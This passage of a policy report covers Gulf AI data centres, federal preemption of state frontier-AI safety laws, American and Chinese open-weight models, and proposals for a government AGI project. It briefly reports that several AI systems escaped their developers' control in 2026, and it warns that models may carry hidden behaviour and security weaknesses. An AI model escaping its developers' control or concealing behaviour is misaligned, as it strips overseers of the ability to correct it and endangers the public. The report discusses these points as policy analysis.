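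The war weakened the commercial case for the region but didn't destroy it. Cheap energy is worth less to a cloud company if it has to pay for missile defences and explain outages to its customers. But in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, Alexander (2026) argues that the region is still well placed to play a large part in AI, and Humain says its building plans are on schedule. Leber and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect companies to be slow to invest while the war continues, and they note that G42 has less talent and capacity than the American cloud giants.

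The Commerce Department cited the UAE's support for the American campaign as a reason for the July rule, which gave the country easier access to chips just as it became a more dangerous place to put them. The war is strong evidence for Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's warning about dependence, because Iran has shown that it can disrupt American computing in the Gulf without striking the United States.

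Spreading the campus out would protect it from missiles but make it harder to supervise. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and companies would have to guard model weights in more places. Spreading out might also make the Gulf less attractive for frontier training, which is easier when the chips are close together. However, companies are getting better at linking distant data centres.

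## Federal preemption of state AI safety laws

Only the federal government can decide which foreigners may buy American chips, but states can regulate AI companies that do business within their borders. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier models. Congress has not passed one, but it could override the state laws through preemption, the principle that federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law or when Congress reserves a subject for itself.

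People use "preemption" for several different policies. A moratorium bars states from regulating AI and replaces their laws with little or nothing. A replacement standard also displaces state laws, but it gives AI companies federal duties instead. A federal minimum, or floor, sets nationwide duties and lets states add stricter ones. Republican leaders asked Congress for a moratorium in 2025. Members of both parties drafted replacement standards in the summer of 2026, and three House members proposed a floor that November.

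### What the state laws require

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting order. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws aim to prevent catastrophes, which they define in nearly the same way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A catastrophe is a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

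A large developer must publish a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that in California, the framework describes how the company finds and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased model weights and what it would do in an emergency. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines.

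| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
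| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three laws requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model. The fines are also small for companies of this size, since $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer required to publish a framework.

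The Illinois House passed the law unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, the Daily Herald reported. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill, without any federal safety rules to replace the state laws. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models and automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

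Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to ban state AI regulation. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected. Cruz tried to save the ban by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years, but she withdrew her support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost, so the count overstates the opposition.

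Republican leaders tried again that November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Trump supported him, writing that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill", and Congress left it out of the bill.

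### The December 2025 order and the courts

Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The AI Action Plan had already proposed using federal funds this way.

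An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. It could argue that a law violates the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that bars states from placing excessive burdens on trade with other states, even when Congress hasn't legislated on the matter. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argued that bills in California and New York risked imposing such burdens because much of their cost would fall on people outside those states. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, California's earlier safety bill.

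Two Supreme Court cases about pork suggest that the argument would be hard to win. In 2023 the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farmers who had to comply were in other states. California lost an earlier case, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), because a federal law expressly barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. A state is therefore in a much stronger position when Congress hasn't acted, which helps explain why supporters of preemption kept going back to Congress.

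The order didn't stop states from passing laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois followed in July 2026. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) examined the choices the state faced.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light federal law that would override state ones. Blackburn released her own draft that month, the Trump America AI Act, which would displace at least some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. She had helped defeat a moratorium that offered nothing in return, but she was willing to limit the states as part of a broader federal law.

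### The Great American AI Act and its successor

The first serious attempt to trade preemption for safety rules came in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people sold and used them. It would also have turned the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal rules that state attorneys general could help enforce, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

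In return, the draft copied most of the state laws' duties and added audits every six months. Licensed private auditors would have checked whether a large developer was following the law and whether its precautions were good enough. Violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year and the job of supervising the auditors.

Most safety groups opposed it anyway. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it.

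In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, made the most detailed case against the trade. He called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative" because it overrode too many state laws. He expected courts to look at what a law did in practice, as the Supreme Court had in *Harris*. In that case, California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the justices treated the ban as a rule about how slaughterhouses operate. Similarly, courts might treat a chatbot law as a law about AI development if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

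On that reading, the draft would have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden many states' rules on chatbots for children. Bullock worried even more about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI would be more dangerous and stricter rules might have more support.

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes three levels of duty. Every frontier developer would report on its models and on serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending would also need an auditor to confirm that they followed their own safety frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would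 need a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

The bill would override state rules on only three subjects: transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. It would still displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but leave states free to protect children and regulate most uses of AI. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to a statement from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases.

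ARI still had objections to the new bill. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that the state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. The new bill's preemption had no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years. The bill also let companies decide whether to release a dangerous model, unless the government intervened.

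On 19 November 2026, shortly after the midterm elections, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of another alternative, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states go further. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, who represents Utah, said she wanted to leave room for her own state's safeguards. By early December, the three had not published the text of a bill, and Congress had passed neither proposal.

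### Whether a patchwork of state laws helps China

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told Congress in 2025 that accepting a patchwork in an "AI Cold War" would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot". He cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that states were considering, including over 130 in New York (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

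That number is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because most bills never pass and many that do concern other issues, such as fake videos or discrimination. Only three states have passed comprehensive safety laws for frontier models, and those laws are similar. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) presents the Illinois law as another piece of an emerging patchwork, partly because it requires audits that the other states don't.

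Different rules are most harmful when they contradict each other. King warns that contradictory laws could force a company to make different products for different states. But a developer can obey all three existing laws at once by publishing one framework, following the shortest reporting deadline everywhere and hiring an auditor for Illinois. After that, the additional costs are mainly separate filings, fees and legal advice.

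Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company employs ten people for each of three states at $400,000 a year per person and pays $10 million for its audit. The total of $22 million is 4.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only about 0.4% for one that earns $5 billion. The burden could matter to a small developer but have little effect on the companies that determine how far America is ahead of China.

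The effect of safety rules also looks small beside that of chip smuggling. In an Astral Codex Ten article, Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules would barely change America's advantage in computing power, and he cites a projection that smuggling would cut its advantage in newly added computing power from 31-fold to tenfold. Even if the rules had ten times the effect he estimates, smuggling would still matter far more.

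Since August 2023, China has generally required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a government security assessment and register their algorithms. Such rules can cause more delay than anything in the three American laws, as Baidu's six-month wait to release its chatbot shows. But they are largely meant to control political content, and they don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. A Chinese company could therefore train a dangerous model in-house without having to publish anything like the framework that California requires.

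State AI safety laws could in principle apply to Chinese companies, since their thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, not nationality. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office. Federal officials would have some of the same trouble, so replacing state laws with a federal one wouldn't by itself solve it.

The patchwork argument is stronger when applied to future laws. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Few developers would give up that much business, so a single large state can in effect make rules for the whole country. If California required a six-month review before each release, the delay could use up most of America's lead over China, and voters in other states would have had no say.

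So far, the strictest state proposals have failed. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. But states may yet pass stricter laws, because several AI systems escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026, which made such laws more popular. That possibility is why safety advocates want states to keep the power to pass them and why some hawks want to remove it.

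The danger from future state laws, if real, supports having a single national rule but doesn't settle how strict it should be. A strict federal law would end the patchwork as well as a weak one would. Anyone who cites the patchwork to defend a moratorium on state laws without a federal standard must therefore also argue that America would be better off with no AI safety rules at all.

Congress could also reduce duplication without preempting the existing laws, because all three let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard that the state accepts. Illinois also requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI calls the state-by-state route to a national standard "reverse federalism." This route works only as long as the state laws match, so it offers less certainty than an act of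 Congress.

### Which hawks wanted preemption

Concern about China doesn't predict a politician's view of preemption. In August 2020 Beijing sanctioned Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley for criticizing its conduct in Hong Kong. Five years later Cruz led the campaign for the moratorium on state AI laws, and Hawley opposed it.

Cruz sees state regulation as an obstacle to beating China. Hawley wants to cut China off from American AI, but he also distrusts the American companies that make it and wants states to be able to protect children from their products. Blackburn, another longtime critic of Beijing, shared his concern for children and also worried about musicians whose voices AI could imitate. Steve Bannon and other populists campaigned against the moratorium, which they saw as a gift to the technology industry.

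Some conservatives also question whether the state laws conflict as much as the White House says. In *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, looked for common ground among the laws. In September 2026, the institute joined safety groups in asking the Senate to let states keep adding their own rules.

Many of the strongest supporters of preemption weren't security hawks on chips. David Sacks, for example, opposed both AI safety regulation and strict limits on chip sales. In November 2025 Trump warned that state AI laws would let China catch up. In December he signed the order against those laws, and his administration agreed to let China buy H200 chips. A security hawk who cares mainly about the American lead over China should have been much more alarmed by the chip decision than by state laws. Some politicians seem to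 have used China as an argument for a policy they wanted for other reasons.

That isn't true of everyone who wants a national standard. Obernolte, whose bill would impose real duties on the largest companies, has argued that a clear federal framework would help America keep its lead. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. They can want developers to follow safety rules and still want only one set of rules.

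### What safety advocates would accept in exchange

Many safety advocates would give up some state laws for a strong federal one. Bullock thinks most of them would support, or at least stop opposing, a "one-to-one" trade in which a federal law preempts only state laws on the same subject. Under this trade, Congress could replace state audits of frontier developers with federal audits, but it couldn't use the same law to cancel state rules on chatbots for children.

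Bullock sees this as more than a concession to the other side, because states can't do everything that's needed. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of those who approved everything. It could also set a minimum standard for safety frameworks. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to make it publish more.

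The federal government also has far more staff and expertise than Illinois, and Bullock doubts that any state could handle a serious threat to national security. This gives hawks a reason to want federal oversight as well. But that argument depends on the Commerce Department doing the work properly, and Bullock notes that its head, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

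ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets stricter conditions. Under its proposal, the government, not the companies, must have the final say on safety standards. Frontier models would have to pass tests before release, and officials would need a clear legal procedure for stopping a dangerous one. Even then, Congress could override state law only on the tests and reports that the federal system covered. Companies would remain liable under other state laws, and complying with the federal rules wouldn't protect them from lawsuits.

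Other advocates want a floor instead of a trade. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards and for states to keep the right to exceed them (ARI, 2026). ARI also signed the letter, although its own conditions allow narrow preemption. It may prefer a floor but accept a trade if it can't get one.

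In October, safety advocates who had praised the FRONTIER Act attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating, even though the two bills would override roughly the same state laws. They objected to the federal oversight that Anthropic's bill offered in exchange. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that auditors could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. The department also couldn't set standards for what counted as safe, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language would be revised.

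Two details of the FRONTIER Act matter to anyone considering the trade. The first is timing, which Carson raised. Congress could address it by leaving state laws in force until the federal auditors are ready. The second is that, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, nothing in the bill links preemption to the federal transparency rules. Companies might persuade judges that those rules violate their right to free speech, and the ban on state laws could remain after the rules were struck down. Safety advocates would then have traded three working state laws for the kind of moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties.

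## American open-weight models after DeepSeek

The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would work only while the developer still controlled it. If the developer had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model.

American companies offer most of their best models as a service, keeping the weights on their own servers, where customers send questions. They can watch for misuse, ban a customer or switch a model off, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026. A company that publishes its weights loses this control, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards. Users benefit because they can adapt the model, keep their data on their own machines and avoid paying the developer for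 each question.

Safety advocates have worried about open weights for years. Many hawks used to worry too, but some now want America to publish more open-weight models.

### How hawks changed their minds

Before 2025, hawks mainly feared that open American models would help China's military. In May 2024 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, joined three colleagues in proposing the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to restrict exports of AI models, including open-weight ones. That November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in China.

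The story embarrassed Meta, but it was weak evidence that Llama had helped the Chinese military much. The model was small and out of date, and Chinese companies were by then publishing comparable models.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had shown the value of this method a few months earlier, but most American companies had not yet publicly matched it. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, R1 marked the first time a Chinese developer seemed to have innovated ahead of most American ones, though reports soon suggested that DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI's models. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1's release.

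People first argued about what R1 meant for chip controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* took the opposite view, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who made the most detailed case.

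Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's low training cost was at best in line with the existing trend. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. Roughly a year earlier, Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability fell about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much by then. He halved that figure because V3 was somewhat worse, so a cost of about an eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. R1 impressed him less than V3 because the extra training that produces reasoning was new and still cheap, so several companies could copy OpenAI's results for a short time.

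He then argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, since companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected AI better than almost everyone at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. A country can hide a purchase of that size but would struggle to hide one of $100 billion. If the controls held, only America and its allies would have AI this capable, at least for a while. Otherwise, China would have it too and might put more of its talent and money into military uses.

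A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China could steal the first such models. It added that Amodei could reply that China might not have enough chips to run them. This reply helps explain how a hawk can consistently support both chip controls and open American models, since a country short of chips can't run millions of copies of even a free model.

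Others concluded from R1 that America should publish weights of its own, a question Amodei's essay doesn't discuss. Any developer could download R1, adapt it and build a business on it, so hawks began to fear that much of the world would build on R1 unless America offered an open model as good. Within days, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and by July the AI Action Plan was encouraging American companies to release open models.

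### How much American companies use Chinese models

Chinese models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax lead worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, two popular sites for finding and running models, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The article describes *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Two Loops* argues that openness helps China improve its AI despite its shortage of chips, because cheap models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, which produce data that developers can use to make the next models better.

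The best evidence about American companies comes from Moolenaar's investigation with Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. Their committees published a report on 20 November 2026, after seven months of briefings and document requests. They studied Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and called the three "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

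Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. DoorDash told the congressional committees that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

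These companies have ordinary commercial reasons for their choice. The report found that Chinese models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance customers wanted. It compares this to the case of Huawei, whose equipment small American phone carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

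The two chairmen made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for where models come from, and have suppliers list the AI components in their products;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
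- test Chinese models systematically.

Moolenaar was calling for a national effort to produce open American models two and a half years after he tried to make it easier to restrict their export. The two positions are compatible if he would still withhold the most powerful models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings under a headline that accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Howard Lutnick had used the same word to describe the effect he hoped American chips would have on Chinese developers.

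The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, and Airbnb runs its models in the United States, which the committees agreed greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. A company that uses a downloaded model also doesn't contribute to the loop the Commission describes unless it shares its data. Beijing can't switch off a model that an American company has downloaded. Safety advocates are alarmed that nobody can recall published weights, but this also protects users from this kind of pressure. Users still depend on China for the next version, and Beijing could stop foreign releases or developers could begin to charge. The report says some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

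Its warning about hidden behaviour is more serious. A Chinese model could contain security weaknesses that ordinary tests don't find, and a company that adapts and renames the model may pass them on to customers who don't know where it came from. Tracing where models come from would help whether a Chinese or an American company built them, so safety advocates have reason to support that recommendation too.

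According to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*, the White House and Congress were considering proposals in July 2026 to ban or severely limit open-weight models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and much of Silicon Valley was resisting.

### What America has released

Meta was the leading American publisher of open models until 2025. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April, and in July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the larger one the most capable American open model at the time, but placed it slightly behind the best models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google, Nvidia and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI have also released open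 models.

American companies haven't caught up since. The Washington Examiner article called Kimi K3 the world's leading open-weight model, and in November the House chairmen were still looking for an American competitor. America leads by perhaps four to eight months overall but trails in open models because its companies keep their best models closed. Techstrong IT attributes this to commercial pressure and safety concerns.

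An American model doesn't have to be the world's most powerful to win back customers such as Airbnb, because tasks like summarising a support call are fairly easy. The Commission's paper cites Nvidia research finding that small models could handle most routine steps in automated tasks at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models, according to an article on longform.social. China's open developers already dominate small models, so a programme aimed at building the most powerful model might miss much of the market.

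### When an American release adds risk

The safety objection to open weights is that anyone can get them, including criminals and terrorists, and nobody can take them back if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

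Supporters of American releases reply that an American model gives criminals nothing new if they can already download an equally capable Chinese one. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the test behind this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with other models or older tools such as search engines.

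Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best downloadable Chinese model scores 50 on a test of hacking and an American company's best private model scores 80. If the company publishes a smaller model that scores 45, attackers gain almost nothing, but if it publishes its best model, they get one that scores 30 points higher than the Chinese model. A Chinese developer might publish an equally capable model six months later anyway. But if attackers did $2 billion of damage a month with the better model instead of $500 million, publishing it six months early would add $9 billion of damage.

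So the reply works only if the American model is no more dangerous than the models people can already download, and this must be true of each danger separately. A model that is average at hacking could still be unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

OpenAI ran a version of this test before it released gpt-oss. To estimate what a determined attacker might achieve, it trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with its closed o3 model and with Chinese open models. The copies fell short of o3. They were slightly better than existing open models at some biological tasks, but OpenAI concluded that the release wouldn't substantially increase what open models could do. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it made the right comparison, and the result suggests that the reply mostly held for gpt-oss.

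Downloadable models have improved a great deal since then. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. On this measure, publishing a model like Mythos Preview would have added a great deal of risk in April but much less in September. This is consistent with the finding that Kimi K3 scored less than half as well at hacking as the top American models, because Mythos Preview was already several months old by September and the best American models had improved in the meantime.

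The hawks' old complaint about Llama also depends largely on whether the American model is better than China's own. A worse model teaches Chinese developers little and gives the Chinese army nothing it lacks, but a better one helps both. Hawks and safety advocates should therefore both object when an American company publishes the weights of a model better than China's. Hawks have an additional reason to object, because attackers could download the model on its first day, before American companies had time to fix flaws in their software.

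Applying the test to one release at a time can also understate the danger. If an American company publishes a model slightly better than China's best, and a Chinese company answers with one slightly better than that, each can truthfully say it added very little, but after ten rounds the total could be large. The danger stops growing only if one side settles for matching the other, and companies that want to attract developers have a reason to do slightly better.

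America may be able to compete mostly on things that don't make a model more dangerous, such as price, speed and generous licence terms. Some uses, such as customer service, don't require any knowledge of viruses. Coding is harder to separate from dangerous abilities. Cursor's customers want a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in software, but such a model is usually also good at finding faults to exploit, which is the ability that would most worry a bank.

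A law that let officials block the release of an American model would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. The government has more legal freedom to refuse to buy a model, and some of the House chairmen's recommendations would require only that. But purchasing rules do little to prevent misuse, because they don't bind criminals.

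### Safety researchers who favour open weights

Some safety researchers want more open models for reasons that have little to do with China. Those who study a model's internal calculations need its weights, since they can't trace these calculations by sending questions to a company's server. Open models also let outsiders check a developer's claims and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model in the middle of a study. Some researchers also fear that a few companies or governments will control all the powerful AI, which open weights make less likely.

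Others are trying to make open models safer to release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data so that the model never learned the material. The gap in its knowledge persisted through a good deal of further training on such texts. But the model could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt, and the models in the experiment were small.

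These are good reasons to publish a wide range of models, but most of them don't require publishing the best ones. A researcher can learn a lot about how models work from one that is a year old. Research on dangers that appear only in the most capable systems does require those systems, but a company could give trusted researchers supervised access to the weights. Safety advocates who oppose publishing frontier weights can support nearly everything else on this list.

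### Whether Beijing will keep allowing open releases

These calculations all assume that Chinese companies will keep publishing strong models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials were worried about what Mythos could do to Chinese software. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the story as carried by The Straits Times, also reports that Chinese legal experts proposed in May that basic open-source tools need only a simple filing, while the government could bar the most sensitive models from public release or keep them within China.

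On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The document already requires companies to register before they export any of them. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), the controls would apply to large models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or are among the ten most capable in the world. Those limits could cover China's best open models. The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software flaws.

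For now, Beijing seems to want the releases to continue. A ministry spokesman told the state news agency Xinhua that companies publishing open-source technology would get licences almost automatically, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. A social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to publish models and license them abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available to download while the government consulted on the draft. Public comments closed on 15 November. The draft would let Beijing stop the most powerful releases later.

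The Chinese draft covers sending a restricted model's weights abroad, but not foreigners' use of the model over the internet. The United States did roughly the opposite in 2026, when it briefly required a licence for foreigners to use Mythos and Fable online and later dropped the licence requirement for exporting closed models' weights. The Chinese approach makes more sense to a safety advocate, because a company can monitor a model that it hosts.

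If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, the Chinese models already released would stay in circulation but gradually fall behind. American companies would have less need to publish open models to compete with them, and each more capable American release would add more risk because no equally capable Chinese model would be available to download. A hawk might still want America to publish, to win the customers China had abandoned, but a safety advocate would have a much stronger case for asking American companies to stop too.

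## A government project to build AGI

Some people in Washington want a single national effort to build AGI, with the government deciding who can access the model's weights. This is nearly the opposite of publishing the weights for anyone to use. They often call it a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### Four things people call a Manhattan Project

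People use the name for at least four policies, which differ in who owns the AI labs and who gives the orders.

| Policy | Who owns the AI labs | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Public science | Private companies | Pays for computing power, data and research at its own laboratories and universities |
| Partnership | Private companies | Pays the companies and helps to guard them, on terms they accept by contract |
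| Compulsory direction | Private companies | Orders them to supply or build something whether they agree or not |
| Nationalisation | The government | Runs the labs itself or hires a contractor to do it |

The Manhattan Project combined several of these arrangements. The Army ran it and the government owned the factories, but companies such as DuPont built and operated them under contract. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Private investors have put more than $1 trillion into AI, so buying out the leading labs would cost much more.

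Partly for this reason, many proposals call only for a partnership between government and companies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* dismisses a new Manhattan Project as unfeasible. Its model is Operation Warp Speed, the programme in which the first Trump administration worked with drug companies to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

Nationalisation got more attention in 2026, mostly for reasons that had little to do with China. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. He argued that an industry couldn't threaten everyone's office job and also fall out with the military. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests turning the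 companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them.

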